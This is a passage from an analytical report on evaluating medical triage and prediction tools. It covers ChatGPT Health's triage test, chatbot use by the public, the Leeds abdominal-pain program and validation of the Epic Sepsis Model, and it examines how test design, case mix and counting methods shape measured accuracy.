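The exclusion covers only tools for health professionals, so the FDA considers software that advises patients to meet the definition of a device. Under other policies, however, it chooses not to enforce its rules on some symptom checkers. According to Covington, the January guidance added nothing on health chatbots or symptom checkers.

A general chatbot's regulatory status also depends on what its maker says it is for. OpenAI says ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). Yet at launch in January 2026, OpenAI also said the product could recommend how urgently a user should see a clinician, which is effectively triage. HealthBench, the company's set of test conversations, includes emergency referral as a core theme. Within weeks of the launch, about 40 million people a day were using the tool for health questions,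 according to OpenAI figures cited in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

### What the ChatGPT Health test measured

A team at Mount Sinai's medical school in New York tested ChatGPT Health two days after its launch. The main result in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* is that the product undertriaged 52% of emergencies, but that figure depends heavily on how the team built the test.

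The researchers wrote 30 clinical scenarios, each in two versions, one with test results and vital signs and one with symptoms and history only. They ran each of the 60 versions under 16 conditions, covering every combination of the patient's race (Black or white), the patient's gender, whether someone played down the symptoms, and whether there was a barrier to care such as a lack of transport. This gave 960 responses. Three doctors had set the correct level for each case on a four-step scale: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

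The emergency department was the single correct answer in only two of the 30 scenarios, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood). These two scenarios, each tested in two versions under 16 conditions, produced 64 responses, 33 of which recommended care that was not urgent enough.

| Emergency | Responses | Undertriaged |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 32 | 28 (88%) |
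| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 32 | 5 (16%) |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis, aortic dissection | 128 | 0 |
| All six | 192 | 33 (17%) |

The team added the four textbook emergencies after a reviewer questioned the small number of cases, and ran them more than two weeks later, possibly on a different version of the product. Adding them cuts the undertriage rate from 52% to 17%, so neither percentage is a good estimate for emergencies in general. The sixteen conditions do little to make up for the small number of cases, because changing a patient's race or gender made little difference to the answers. A reviewer argued in the journal's published review file that, for this reason, the team had not really stress-tested the product 960 times.

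The test may also have been too lenient. In 12 scenarios, including suspected appendicitis and internal bleeding, the doctors accepted either the emergency department or a visit within 24 to 48 hours as correct. ChatGPT Health scored 99.5% on these, but it would have scored at least as well by telling every patient to book a visit within 24 to 48 hours. These were also the most useful scenarios for testing how it handles borderline cases.

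The asthma result is still worrying. The patient had used an inhaler four times in 12 hours with only partial relief, and breathing tests showed reduced airflow and raised carbon dioxide, which can be an early sign of respiratory failure. The product often described the warning signs correctly but then reassured the patient, for example because they could still speak in full sentences. The researchers concluded that it recognises emergencies with classic symptoms but struggles when the danger lies in how the illness is likely to progress. The results fit that conclusion, but comparing two scenarios with four is a weak basis for a general rule.

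In cases with two acceptable levels, answers also shifted to a different level more often when someone played down the symptoms (13.3%, compared with 3.3% otherwise), and about half of the shifts were towards less urgent care. The researchers found no significant effect of race or gender, but the estimate for race was too imprecise to rule out a substantial difference.

The product's crisis banner, which directs people with suicidal thoughts to a helpline, appeared inconsistently. In one scenario it appeared in all 16 responses to messages containing only symptoms and history, and in none of the 16 responses to messages that also contained test results. Overall, it appeared in 16 of 96 responses (17%) for patients who had identified a method and in 25 of 128 (20%) for the others. These counts support a weaker claim than the one in Mount Sinai's press release, which describes the alerts as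 "inverted relative to clinical risk".

### Whether the format caused the failures

OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that it updates the model continuously, according to Pulse's *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds*. The study's prompts were unusual because they told the product to rely only on the message, choose exactly one letter from A to D and answer without asking questions. The researchers accept that this may have suppressed the hedged advice that an ordinary chat would produce. They also argue that real use is unlikely to go better, since patients give less complete and less orderly information.

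Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested OpenAI's objection on other models because ChatGPT Health was not available in their region. They began with 17 scenarios of their own. On an asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer freely. GPT-5.2 went from 4 of 25 to 25 of 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. On their own, these first results would make the objection look very strong.

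They then ran the original 60 cases through six models and changed one thing at a time. A doctor checked that the rewritten patient messages kept the same facts and urgency.

| Patient's message | Form of answer | Correct level, all 60 cases | Undertriage, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | One letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
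| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 84.4% | 21% |

Free text gave the worst result here, mostly because of the scale. Every free-text answer that counted as undertriage had advised the patient to be seen the same day, but the scale has no step between "now" and "24 to 48 hours", so these answers scored as "24 to 48 hours". Many answers also told the patient to go to hospital if a further check gave a bad result, which a single-message test cannot follow up.

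Advice to seek care the same day might be adequate at ten in the morning if the patient's doctor has an appointment available, but it is much less useful at eleven at night, when the emergency department may be the only place open. Doctors also disagree about how urgent such cases are. When one doctor reviewed 15 disputed answers, their own choice of urgency fell within the test's accepted range for only 6.

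The re-test therefore supports part of OpenAI's objection. The 52% figure depends on the format and the scoring, so it should not be read as the share of emergencies that the product misses in use. But the models did not become reliably safer when the researchers let them answer naturally. The re-test also did not involve real conversations, since each patient sent one message and got one reply.

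A conversation could help if the software recognised when it needed to ask a question. The emergency-referral test in *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) has a category for HealthBench conversations in which the need for emergency care depends on facts the patient has not given, and the right response is to ask for them before deciding. A test that allows no questions cannot measure that skill, so a model could do well on it and still give poor advice to a patient who forgets to mention their diabetes.

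### People using chatbots

The most direct evidence on use comes from a randomised study at Oxford, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what they should do. Some participants used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used any source they liked, such as a search engine.

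Working alone, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. The transcripts showed that people did worse because they often left out important details and sometimes ignored correct suggestions.

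The chatbots in the Oxford study are now old, and newer ones might be better at drawing out missing details. The participants were also acting out scenarios, and people who are actually ill might describe their symptoms more carefully, or less carefully if they are frightened. Even so, the study shows a gap that testing a chatbot alone cannot detect, because the gap arises in the exchange between the person and the software. A vignette test can show that a product gives bad advice on a clear description, which is a good reason to hold it back. A good score is much weaker evidence that the product is safe, because the test leaves out the person using it.

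The same caution applies to more favourable results. INFORMS (2026), a professional society for operations research, published a test in which a language model chose the correct emergency triage level in 56% of cases, compared with 59% for humans, and undertriaged only 2 of 100 cases. This is encouraging, but the undertriage figure is a share of all cases, not just emergencies.

Evidence from ordinary general practice is thinner still. *AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 22 studies of AI triage. Nineteen used real patient data from emergency departments or hospitals, three used vignettes or interviews in primary care, and none used real patient data from routine general practice. Patients in England sent 8.3 million online consultation requests to their practices in October 2025, up from about 2.7 million two years earlier. Many of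 those requests are in the patient's own words and already have a clinician's decision recorded. A practice could run a triage tool on them without showing anyone its output, then compare its advice with what the clinicians decided and what happened to the patients afterwards.

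## Whether measured accuracy carries over to another hospital

Premise 2 is that a tool's accuracy holds at the hospital that wants to use it. Doctors ran into a problem with this premise half a century ago, when a program that diagnosed abdominal pain better than senior doctors in Leeds did worse elsewhere. Hasman's *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* describes the program as one of the first decision-support systems used in clinical practice and the first to be thoroughly evaluated.

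### The Leeds abdominal-pain program

Tim de Dombal and colleagues built the program for patients who came to the General Infirmary in Leeds with sudden abdominal pain. A doctor recorded the patient's history and examination on a structured form. The program then used Bayes' rule to estimate the probability of seven conditions, including appendicitis and "non-specific" pain, for which doctors never find a cause:

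probability of a disease, given the findings ∝ (share of patients who have the disease) × (share of those patients who show finding 1) × (share who show finding 2) × …

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the program scales the results to add up to 100%. The team estimated the shares from records of real patients, and the program performed worse when it used clinicians' own estimates instead.

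During 1971 the team ran the program on 304 patients without showing its output to the doctors treating them. Its most probable diagnosis matched the final one in 91.8% of cases, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor to see each patient.

Adams, Chan and colleagues then tried the program at eight English hospitals, two of them in Leeds (*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, 1986). It was right in 3,911 of 5,739 cases, or 68.2%. Doctors had left out some patients whose diagnosis seemed obvious, and counting those raises the figure to just over 70%. The change of hospital alone cannot explain the drop of more than 20 percentage points, because other things had changed too. Junior doctors collected the findings, whereas more experienced registrars had done so in 1971, and the new version compared each patient with records of 6,000 people from 13 countries.

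*How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (Sutton, 1989) tested a program of the same kind on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The program was right in 48% to 59% of cases, and an amended version in 56% to 62%. The doctors were right in 65%, so following the program instead of their own judgment would have made them less accurate at these hospitals.

According to Hasman, the Leeds program was hard to move partly because hospitals receive different patients, depending on whom family doctors refer. For example, Adams and colleagues reported that before the program arrived, 51% of the patients at Leeds General Infirmary had non-specific pain, compared with 67% at Whipps Cross in London.

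Such a difference can change which diagnosis is more likely. Suppose a patient's findings are three times as common in appendicitis as in non-specific pain. In the 1971 Leeds series, 28% of patients had appendicitis and 49% had non-specific pain, so the odds are 3 × 28/49, or about 1.7 to 1 in favour of appendicitis. If a second hospital has rates of 15% and 67%, the same findings give 3 × 15/67, or about 1.5 to 1 in favour of non-specific pain. A program that kept the Leeds rates would still diagnose appendicitis in these patients and would usually be wrong.

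The other reason is that doctors elsewhere interpreted the terms on the form differently. De Dombal's team had removed any finding that clinicians read inconsistently and had carefully defined the rest. Even so, Hasman warns that the program could become dangerous where the terms meant something else, and that clinicians there needed training before they could use it well.

A program's accuracy can also drop when it moves between departments of the same hospital. In *Diagnosis of acute abdominal pain in the accident and emergency department*, Wilson, Wilson and colleagues (1977) moved the Leeds system from the surgical wards to the Infirmary's emergency department. Of 1,537 patients recorded as having acute abdominal pain, 341 turned out to have had pain for over a week, pain incidental to another condition, or no pain at all. The team excluded these patients from the analysis, but a nurse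 at the front desk cannot exclude them in advance.

The program was still useful despite its poor transfer. In the eight-hospital study, the first doctor's diagnosis was right in 45.6% of cases before the program arrived and 65.3% afterwards, and the share of inflamed appendixes that burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Forms alone accounted for a good part of the gain, raising accuracy from 45.7% to 56.7% among doctors who used nothing else. *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Sutton, 1989), a separate review, attributes much of the benefit to the forms and to feedback on doctors' performance, and recommends that future work concentrate on those.

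### Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model

The same problem arose with the Epic Sepsis Model at hundreds of hospitals at once. Epic based version 1 on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model is a logistic regression that combines weighted data such as a patient's age, illnesses, vital signs, lab results and medications into a score from 0 to 100. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

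Researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, checked this figure on their own patients and published the result in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They studied 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019 and found an AUROC of 0.63. With an alert threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, their figures give this table:

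| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model raised alerts on 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Its positive predictive value was 12%, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Flagging 18% of patients at random would have found about 18% of the sepsis cases, compared with the model's 33%.

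Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from different definitions of who had sepsis and when it began. Epic counted patients whose hospital billed for sepsis, and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, objects that hospitals bill differently and that clinicians miss cases. The Michigan team counted patients who met federal surveillance criteria for sepsis, or who had a billing code backed by signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. They also excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened.

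In *Performance of bedside tools for predicting infection-related mortality*, only 27 of 347 admissions with sepsis (7.8%) had a billing code for it. That is an extreme figure from one study, but it shows that training labels based on billing codes can miss most patients with the illness.

Singh also said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, because the two sides had measured different things. An earlier study partly supports this view. In *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System*, Bennett, Russell and colleagues (2019) used Epic's kind of label, billing codes, at five Colorado hospitals and got an AUROC of 0.73. That was much closer to Epic's range than Michigan's result was, but still below it, even though the team included an Epic employee. The model beat the hospitals' existing warning score, which reached 0.62.

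Epic disputed the Michigan study in a statement quoted by Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company made three main points:

- The researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. Doctors and nurses on the wards would need a higher one.
- They had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model.
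- In real use, the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

A different threshold would not have changed the AUROC of 0.63, which covers every threshold. A higher one would have reduced the 6,128 false alerts but raised the number of missed patients above 1,709. The argument about tuning is stronger, but if the model needs tuning, a hospital cannot rely on Epic's figures until it has done that. The alerts could have helped the 183 patients who had not received antibiotics in time, but that is one patient for every 38 alerts, and only if staff responded to all 38.

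Later studies found that the model's accuracy varied widely. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston. The model flagged 14.7% of the patients who developed sepsis within six hours, with a PPV of 7.6%. Over the whole hospital stay, it flagged about 41% of the patients who developed sepsis, with a PPV of about 31%, but half of the correct alerts appeared after the sepsis had begun. The researchers thought the ethnic make-up of their patients, 59% Hispanic and 26% Black, had probably contributed to the low accuracy. They did not compare accuracy between ethnic groups, so their definition of sepsis, which differed from Epic's, could have contributed as much.

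*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports published AUROCs for version 1 from 0.47 to 0.83, or from slightly worse than guessing to good.

A study of nine hospitals looked for a pattern in this variation, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from 2020 to mid-2022. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. One likely reason is that sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems. Nine hospitals are too few to separate the effects of the three factors, which tend to occur together. If the pattern is right, neither Michigan's 0.63 nor Epic's 0.83 applies to every hospital.

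### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations were still on version 1.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed version 2 through 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, starting when each one switched it on. Michigan and Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU) are large academic centres that take complex referrals. Emory contributed six academic and community hospitals in Georgia. MetroHealth, in Cleveland, is a safety-net hospital, so it treats many patients with little or no insurance. To compare the sites, the researchers found the threshold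 at each one that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |

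Accuracy carried over to other hospitals fairly well when measured by AUROC alone. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests, and only Michigan's fell below that range, by 0.01. A hospital that looked only at AUROC would have expected similar results everywhere.

The thresholds carried over much less well. A threshold of 14 at Michigan caught the same share of sepsis cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory. Michigan would have missed far more than 40% of its cases with Emory's threshold, and Emory would have had many more false alerts with Michigan's. A vendor's advice to "alert at 30" could therefore be sensible at one hospital and unsafe at another, even with the same software and a similar AUROC.

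The results were weaker for predicting whether sepsis would begin within the next four hours. AUROC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86, and the thresholds that had caught 60% of cases over a whole stay caught 25% to 44%. PPV was 2% to 4%, with 24 to 69 high scores for each correct one. These figures count every 15-minute score separately, which makes them look worse than a count by patient would. With a 12-hour window, there were 21 to 35 high scores for each correct one.

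Epic advises hospitals to disregard the model's scores from the first hour if the patient has no complete blood count yet, so the researchers excluded everyone who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without one. This removed 30.1% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. The 60% sensitivity applies only to the remaining cases, so the model caught about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and about 54% at Emory. Some of the excluded patients were probably so ill on arrival that doctors needed no alert, but the model still had no usable score for them.

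Version 2 did better on every measure at every site than version 1, which ran in the background. Version 1 had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs of 7% to 14%. The comparison may slightly favor version 2 because staff saw only its alerts. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders were part of the researchers' definition of sepsis. They found no change in sepsis rates after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small.

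All four sites had adjusted the model to their own patients before using it, so the study cannot show how version 2 performs as supplied. This gap matters to small hospitals without the staff to adjust the model.

### Case mix and prevalence

Differences in case mix, meaning the kinds of patient and the severity of illness at a site, can change a tool's sensitivity and specificity even when the software and the definition of an urgent case stay the same. In the study of version 2, the two sites where more sepsis began in the emergency department had the higher AUROCs. Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis that begins before patients reach hospital is easier to predict than sepsis that develops in hospital, often on top of another serious illness.

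For *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), Dutta, McMurry and colleagues ran version 2 in silent mode at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals and found the same pattern within one health system. The AUROC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Emergency patients range from people with sprained ankles to people in septic shock, and it is easier to rank such different patients by risk than to rank patients in a unit where everyone is very sick.

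The tool's inputs can also lose their link to the condition it is meant to detect. In *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance*, 95.1% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant link with sepsis in one hospital's emergency department, but only 37.7% did in its intensive care unit. Lactate, a blood marker of poor oxygen supply, was the only variable with a consistent link in all nine services studied. Smaller units produce fewer significant results even when the links are equally strong, so differences in patient numbers may explain part of the contrast. The study's machine-learning models maintained their performance across services better than scores with fixed rules did.

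Scan software has a similar problem. The middle cerebral artery, which supplies much of each side of the brain, has a main trunk called M1 that divides into branches called M2. Software finds blockages in the branches less reliably, and *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery* (Li, Zhang and Zong, 2026) lists this among the known failures of these tools. ContaCT's 60 mm rule can miss such blockages, for example, because dye can travel more than 60 mm along the vessel before reaching them.

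A stroke tool that finds 95% of M1 blockages and 60% of M2 blockages would have an overall sensitivity of about 92% at a hospital where one blockage in ten is in M2, but 81% at a hospital where four in ten are. Brain-haemorrhage tools could vary in the same way, since a trauma centre sees many large, obvious bleeds and a small emergency department may see more faint ones. Li and colleagues describe a similar weakness in software that looks for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall. One tool had an overall sensitivity of 95.7% but was less sensitive to aneurysms under 3 mm.

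Prevalence has a separate effect on PPV, as in the four-system results for version 2. MetroHealth had higher specificity than OHSU (96% against 88%) but lower PPV (20% against 26%), because only 1.8% of its patients in the analysis had sepsis, compared with 6.4% of OHSU's. With OHSU's sepsis rate, MetroHealth's PPV would have been about 50%.

PPV also falls when a scan tool moves from a specialist centre to an ordinary hospital. Half of the scans in ContaCT's clearance test showed a blocked artery, which gives a PPV of 89%. At a specialist stroke centre, where other doctors have already selected the patients, the rate might be 20%, and the PPV would be 68%. At an emergency department that scans many people with dizziness or confusion, the rate might be 5%, and the PPV would be 31%.

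A hospital can correct for prevalence by putting its own rate into the PPV formula, but it cannot do the same for case mix, because a clearance summary rarely gives sensitivity for each kind of patient. The corrected PPV is therefore a first estimate, and it is probably too high for a hospital whose patients are harder to classify.

### Definitions of an urgent case

Dutta and colleagues also showed how much the definition of sepsis matters. They scored the same 198,494 patient encounters against three common definitions: Sepsis-3, which researchers favour and on which the model was trained; SEP-1, the basis for US hospital quality reporting; and the Adult Sepsis Event, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance.

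| Definition | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The model had its best AUROC on SEP-1 but its best PPV on Sepsis-3, so the ranking of the definitions depends on the measure. The gap between 0.85 and 0.94 is almost as large as the gap between Michigan and MetroHealth in the four-system study, even though the patients and the software were the same here. If a hospital compares two vendors' AUROCs without checking which sepsis definition each vendor used, any difference it finds may come from the definitions alone.

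For stroke software, the equivalent choice is which blockages to count. A vendor that counts only M1 blockages could report 95% sensitivity for the tool in the example above. A hospital whose specialists also treat M2 blockages would include the ones the tool missed and get 81% or 92%, depending on its mix of patients. For brain haemorrhage, the choice may be whether to count old blood left after an operation. If it counts, a tool that flags every such scan will be scored as correct each time, but its alerts will irritate neurosurgical staff who already know about the blood.

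### Data feeds and equipment

A tool also depends on how each hospital records its data. The blood count rule is the clearest example, because laboratories and emergency departments differ in how quickly they produce a result. A hospital with slow results loses more of its early sepsis cases, and an accuracy test at a faster hospital would not reveal this.

Hospitals also have to connect the model to their own records. At Mass General Brigham, the team matched each of the model's inputs to the local equivalent and replaced missing values for oxygen delivery with "room air", meaning the patient was breathing without extra oxygen. This is a sensible default if nurses always record oxygen. At a hospital where nurses often type it into free-text notes, the model would score patients on oxygen as healthier than they are. The timing of scores can also differ. In Colorado, Epic's software recalculated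 them about every two hours on 15 selected units, while Michigan's did so every 15 minutes.

Scan software avoids most of these problems because it needs only the image and a few labels, but the image depends on the scanner. Li and colleagues report that a tool for detecting blocked large arteries had a sensitivity of 96.2% in external validation, ranging from 91% to 98% across scanner makers, and that a similar model ranged from 89% to 97%. These figures are probably optimistic. The review notes that such results come from a few highly selected validations, and that its search found hardly any studies with neutral or negative findings.

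A hospital using the make of scanner with the lowest sensitivity (91%) would miss nine of every 100 blocked arteries, compared with two at a hospital using the make with the highest (98%). A small clearance test could easily fail to detect this difference, and a hospital that read only the average of 96.2% would have no reason to suspect it.

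## How test design can overstate usefulness

Premise 3 is that the published measure reflects alerts that staff will see early enough to help. A hospital can confirm a vendor's AUROC on its own patients and still end up with a poor tool, because the test may not measure what nurses need to know. A nurse who sees an alert wants to know whether that patient is about to develop sepsis. Many validation studies test only whether patients who developed sepsis scored higher at some point beforehand than patients who did not, which is an easier task.

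The difference matters for tools that score the same patient repeatedly, such as early-warning scores. Scan software usually gives each scan one result, so the counting problem below does not arise.

### Counting by patient and counting by prediction

Version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model produces a score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays four days has almost 400 scores. Researchers can turn these into an accuracy figure in two main ways.

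Patient-level counting keeps one score per stay, usually the highest. For patients who developed sepsis, that score comes from before onset, or from a set period before onset. For other patients, it can come from any point in the stay. Prediction-level counting keeps every score and checks whether sepsis began within a set period, called the time horizon, after each one.

An invented patient meets the criteria for sepsis 20 hours after arriving. The tool scores this patient only every three hours, to keep the table short. It raises an alert at a score of 25 or above, and the time horizon is eight hours.

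| Hours after arrival | Score | Sepsis within 8 hours? | Prediction-level result | If each alert mutes the next 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34 | No | False alert | False alert |
| 5 | 21 | No | Correctly no alert | No alert |
| 8 | 16 | No | Correctly no alert | No alert |
| 11 | 28 | No | False alert | False alert |
| 14 | 31 | Yes | True alert | Hidden |
| 17 | 42 | Yes | True alert | Hidden |

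Suppose the patient-level count uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset, which is 42. The whole stay then counts as one success. The prediction-level count includes four alerts, two of them false, for a PPV of 50%. Only the prediction-level count reflects the work of a nurse who examined the patient at hours 2 and 11 and found nothing wrong.

Patient-level counting is stricter with patients who never develop sepsis, because one high score at any time counts the patient as a false alert. If the invented patient had recovered without developing sepsis, the alert at hour 2 would have counted against the tool. Because sepsis began 18 hours later, the alert is left out of the calculation. However, five false alerts for one patient without sepsis count only once.

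Wong and colleagues suggest that patient-level figures can help a hospital that wants to put patients on a sepsis watchlist, since the team then makes roughly one decision per patient. A hospital that plans to interrupt nurses with pop-ups needs the prediction-level PPV for the time window in which it expects them to act.

### The Tufts study

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (June 2026) applied both methods to the same patients. The researchers ran version 2 in silent mode at the three hospitals of Tufts Medicine, near Boston, from mid-August to the end of October 2024. They analysed 31,951 hospitalisations, including emergency visits, and sepsis occurred in 1,049 (3.3%). The alert threshold was 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

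The model looked excellent when scored by patient, with an AUROC of 0.86. It caught 62% of sepsis cases with a specificity of 87.6%. Its positive predictive value was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one.

For each hour of the stay, the prediction-level analysis tested whether the highest score from the previous two hours predicted sepsis onset in the next eight. The AUROC fell to 0.62 and the PPV to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

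Part of the fall in PPV comes from lower prevalence, since sepsis occurred in 3.3% of stays but in a much smaller share of eight-hour periods. The fall in AUROC has other causes:

- The patient-level method ignored any early false alerts in patients who later developed sepsis, as in the invented stay.
- Patients without sepsis stayed a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis. Someone who goes home after five hours has only about 20 chances to reach a score of 25.
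- The prediction-level AUROC is an average of separate figures for each hour of the stay, weighted by the number of patients. It therefore compares patients who have been in hospital for the same length of time. The model gets no credit for scoring patients higher soon after arrival, when most sepsis begins (72.4% of cases started within 12 hours).

The team then simulated muting, in which each alert silences further alerts for that patient for eight hours. Many hospitals mute alerts to spare their staff. The AUROC dropped to 0.53, barely better than guessing.

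The last column of the table shows how this can happen. The alert at hour 11 comes nine hours before sepsis begins, so it counts as false. It also silences the tool until hour 19, so the two correct warnings at hours 14 and 17 never appear. The researchers think this pattern is common, because patients who will develop sepsis are often unwell beforehand and set off early alerts. Muting therefore disproportionately affects the patients whose later alerts matter most.

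This result shows a problem with the muting rule more than with the model, whose scores are the same with or without it. It also depends on treating the alert at hour 11 as worthless. A doctor might find nine hours' notice useful, and a nurse might watch the patient more closely for the rest of the day. With a 12-hour horizon, the same alert would count as correct. The researchers accept that prediction-level results depend on such choices and are harder to interpret clinically.

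The study covers one regional health system over 11 weeks and used the model as supplied, without adjusting it to local patients. The researchers expect adjustment to improve the results, and studies at sites that adjusted the model first support them. Wong and colleagues found a prediction-level AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 for version 2 at four health systems. Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 at Mass General Brigham with an eight-hour horizon, compared with 0.89 by patient. A drop from 0.86 to 0.62 is therefore probably near the bad end of what a hospital should expect. The low PPV is more consistent, since it was just as low at the four health systems with a four-hour horizon.

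### When patient-level counting makes a tool look worse

Patient-level counting can also make a tool look worse than it is. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues, 2026) reports on a model trained on American intensive care records and applied to 40,132 intensive care admissions at the Charité hospital in Berlin. Patients without sepsis tended to have more hours of scores than patients with sepsis had before onset. A patient with more scores is likely to have a higher maximum just by chance, so the comparison was biased against the model.

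Cutting the records of patients without sepsis to comparable lengths raised the patient-level AUROC by 0.08 but barely changed the prediction-level AUROC, which was 0.67. Two hospitals could therefore report quite different patient-level figures for the same tool mainly because one sends most patients home after a few hours.

The model in the Berlin study raised 0.55 alarms an hour for patients who did not have sepsis, or about 13 a day for each patient, at a threshold that flagged 80% of the hourly scores in the six hours before sepsis. Muting the alarms for four hours after each one cut this to about three a day. An intensive care nurse looking after two such patients would still get six or seven false alarms every 24 hours, a number that can't be calculated from an AUROC.

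### Scores that depend on clinicians' suspicions

A prediction can also be correct and come before the official onset of sepsis without giving clinicians any new information. Suppose a doctor suspects an infection and orders antibiotics and a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood. If the model uses these orders from the electronic record as inputs, its score rises and triggers an alert about an infection the doctor already suspects. A few hours later the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis, and the validation study counts the alert as a correct early prediction.

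Version 1 of the Epic model used antibiotics as an input. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the model's accuracy depended on scores produced after clinicians had acted. They studied 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. They took the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as the sign that clinicians had recognised the problem. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the sepsis criteria.

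| Scores included | AUROC | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the criteria and before the first order | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The high result in the first row has no clinical value because it includes scores from patients who already had sepsis. The second row shows the usual test. In the third, the model does no better than guessing. Removing only the scores that came after a blood culture order had the largest effect, reducing the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53. Removing only those that came after a fluid order reduced it to 0.61.

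The final drop comes only partly from the model's reliance on orders, because earlier scores also have less information behind them. The median number of orders in the record was 22 at the first sign of treatment and 79 when the patient met the criteria. To separate the two effects, the team built a simple comparison model that used only vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15. On this comparison, thinner data could explain more than half of the Epic model's drop.

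The AUROCs in the last two rows may also be somewhat too low, for the reason found in Berlin. Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score, and patients with sepsis met the criteria a median of 5 hours after admission, while those without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours. This doesn't affect sensitivity, which is calculated only from patients with sepsis. The model flagged one in five of them before anyone had ordered a test or treatment.

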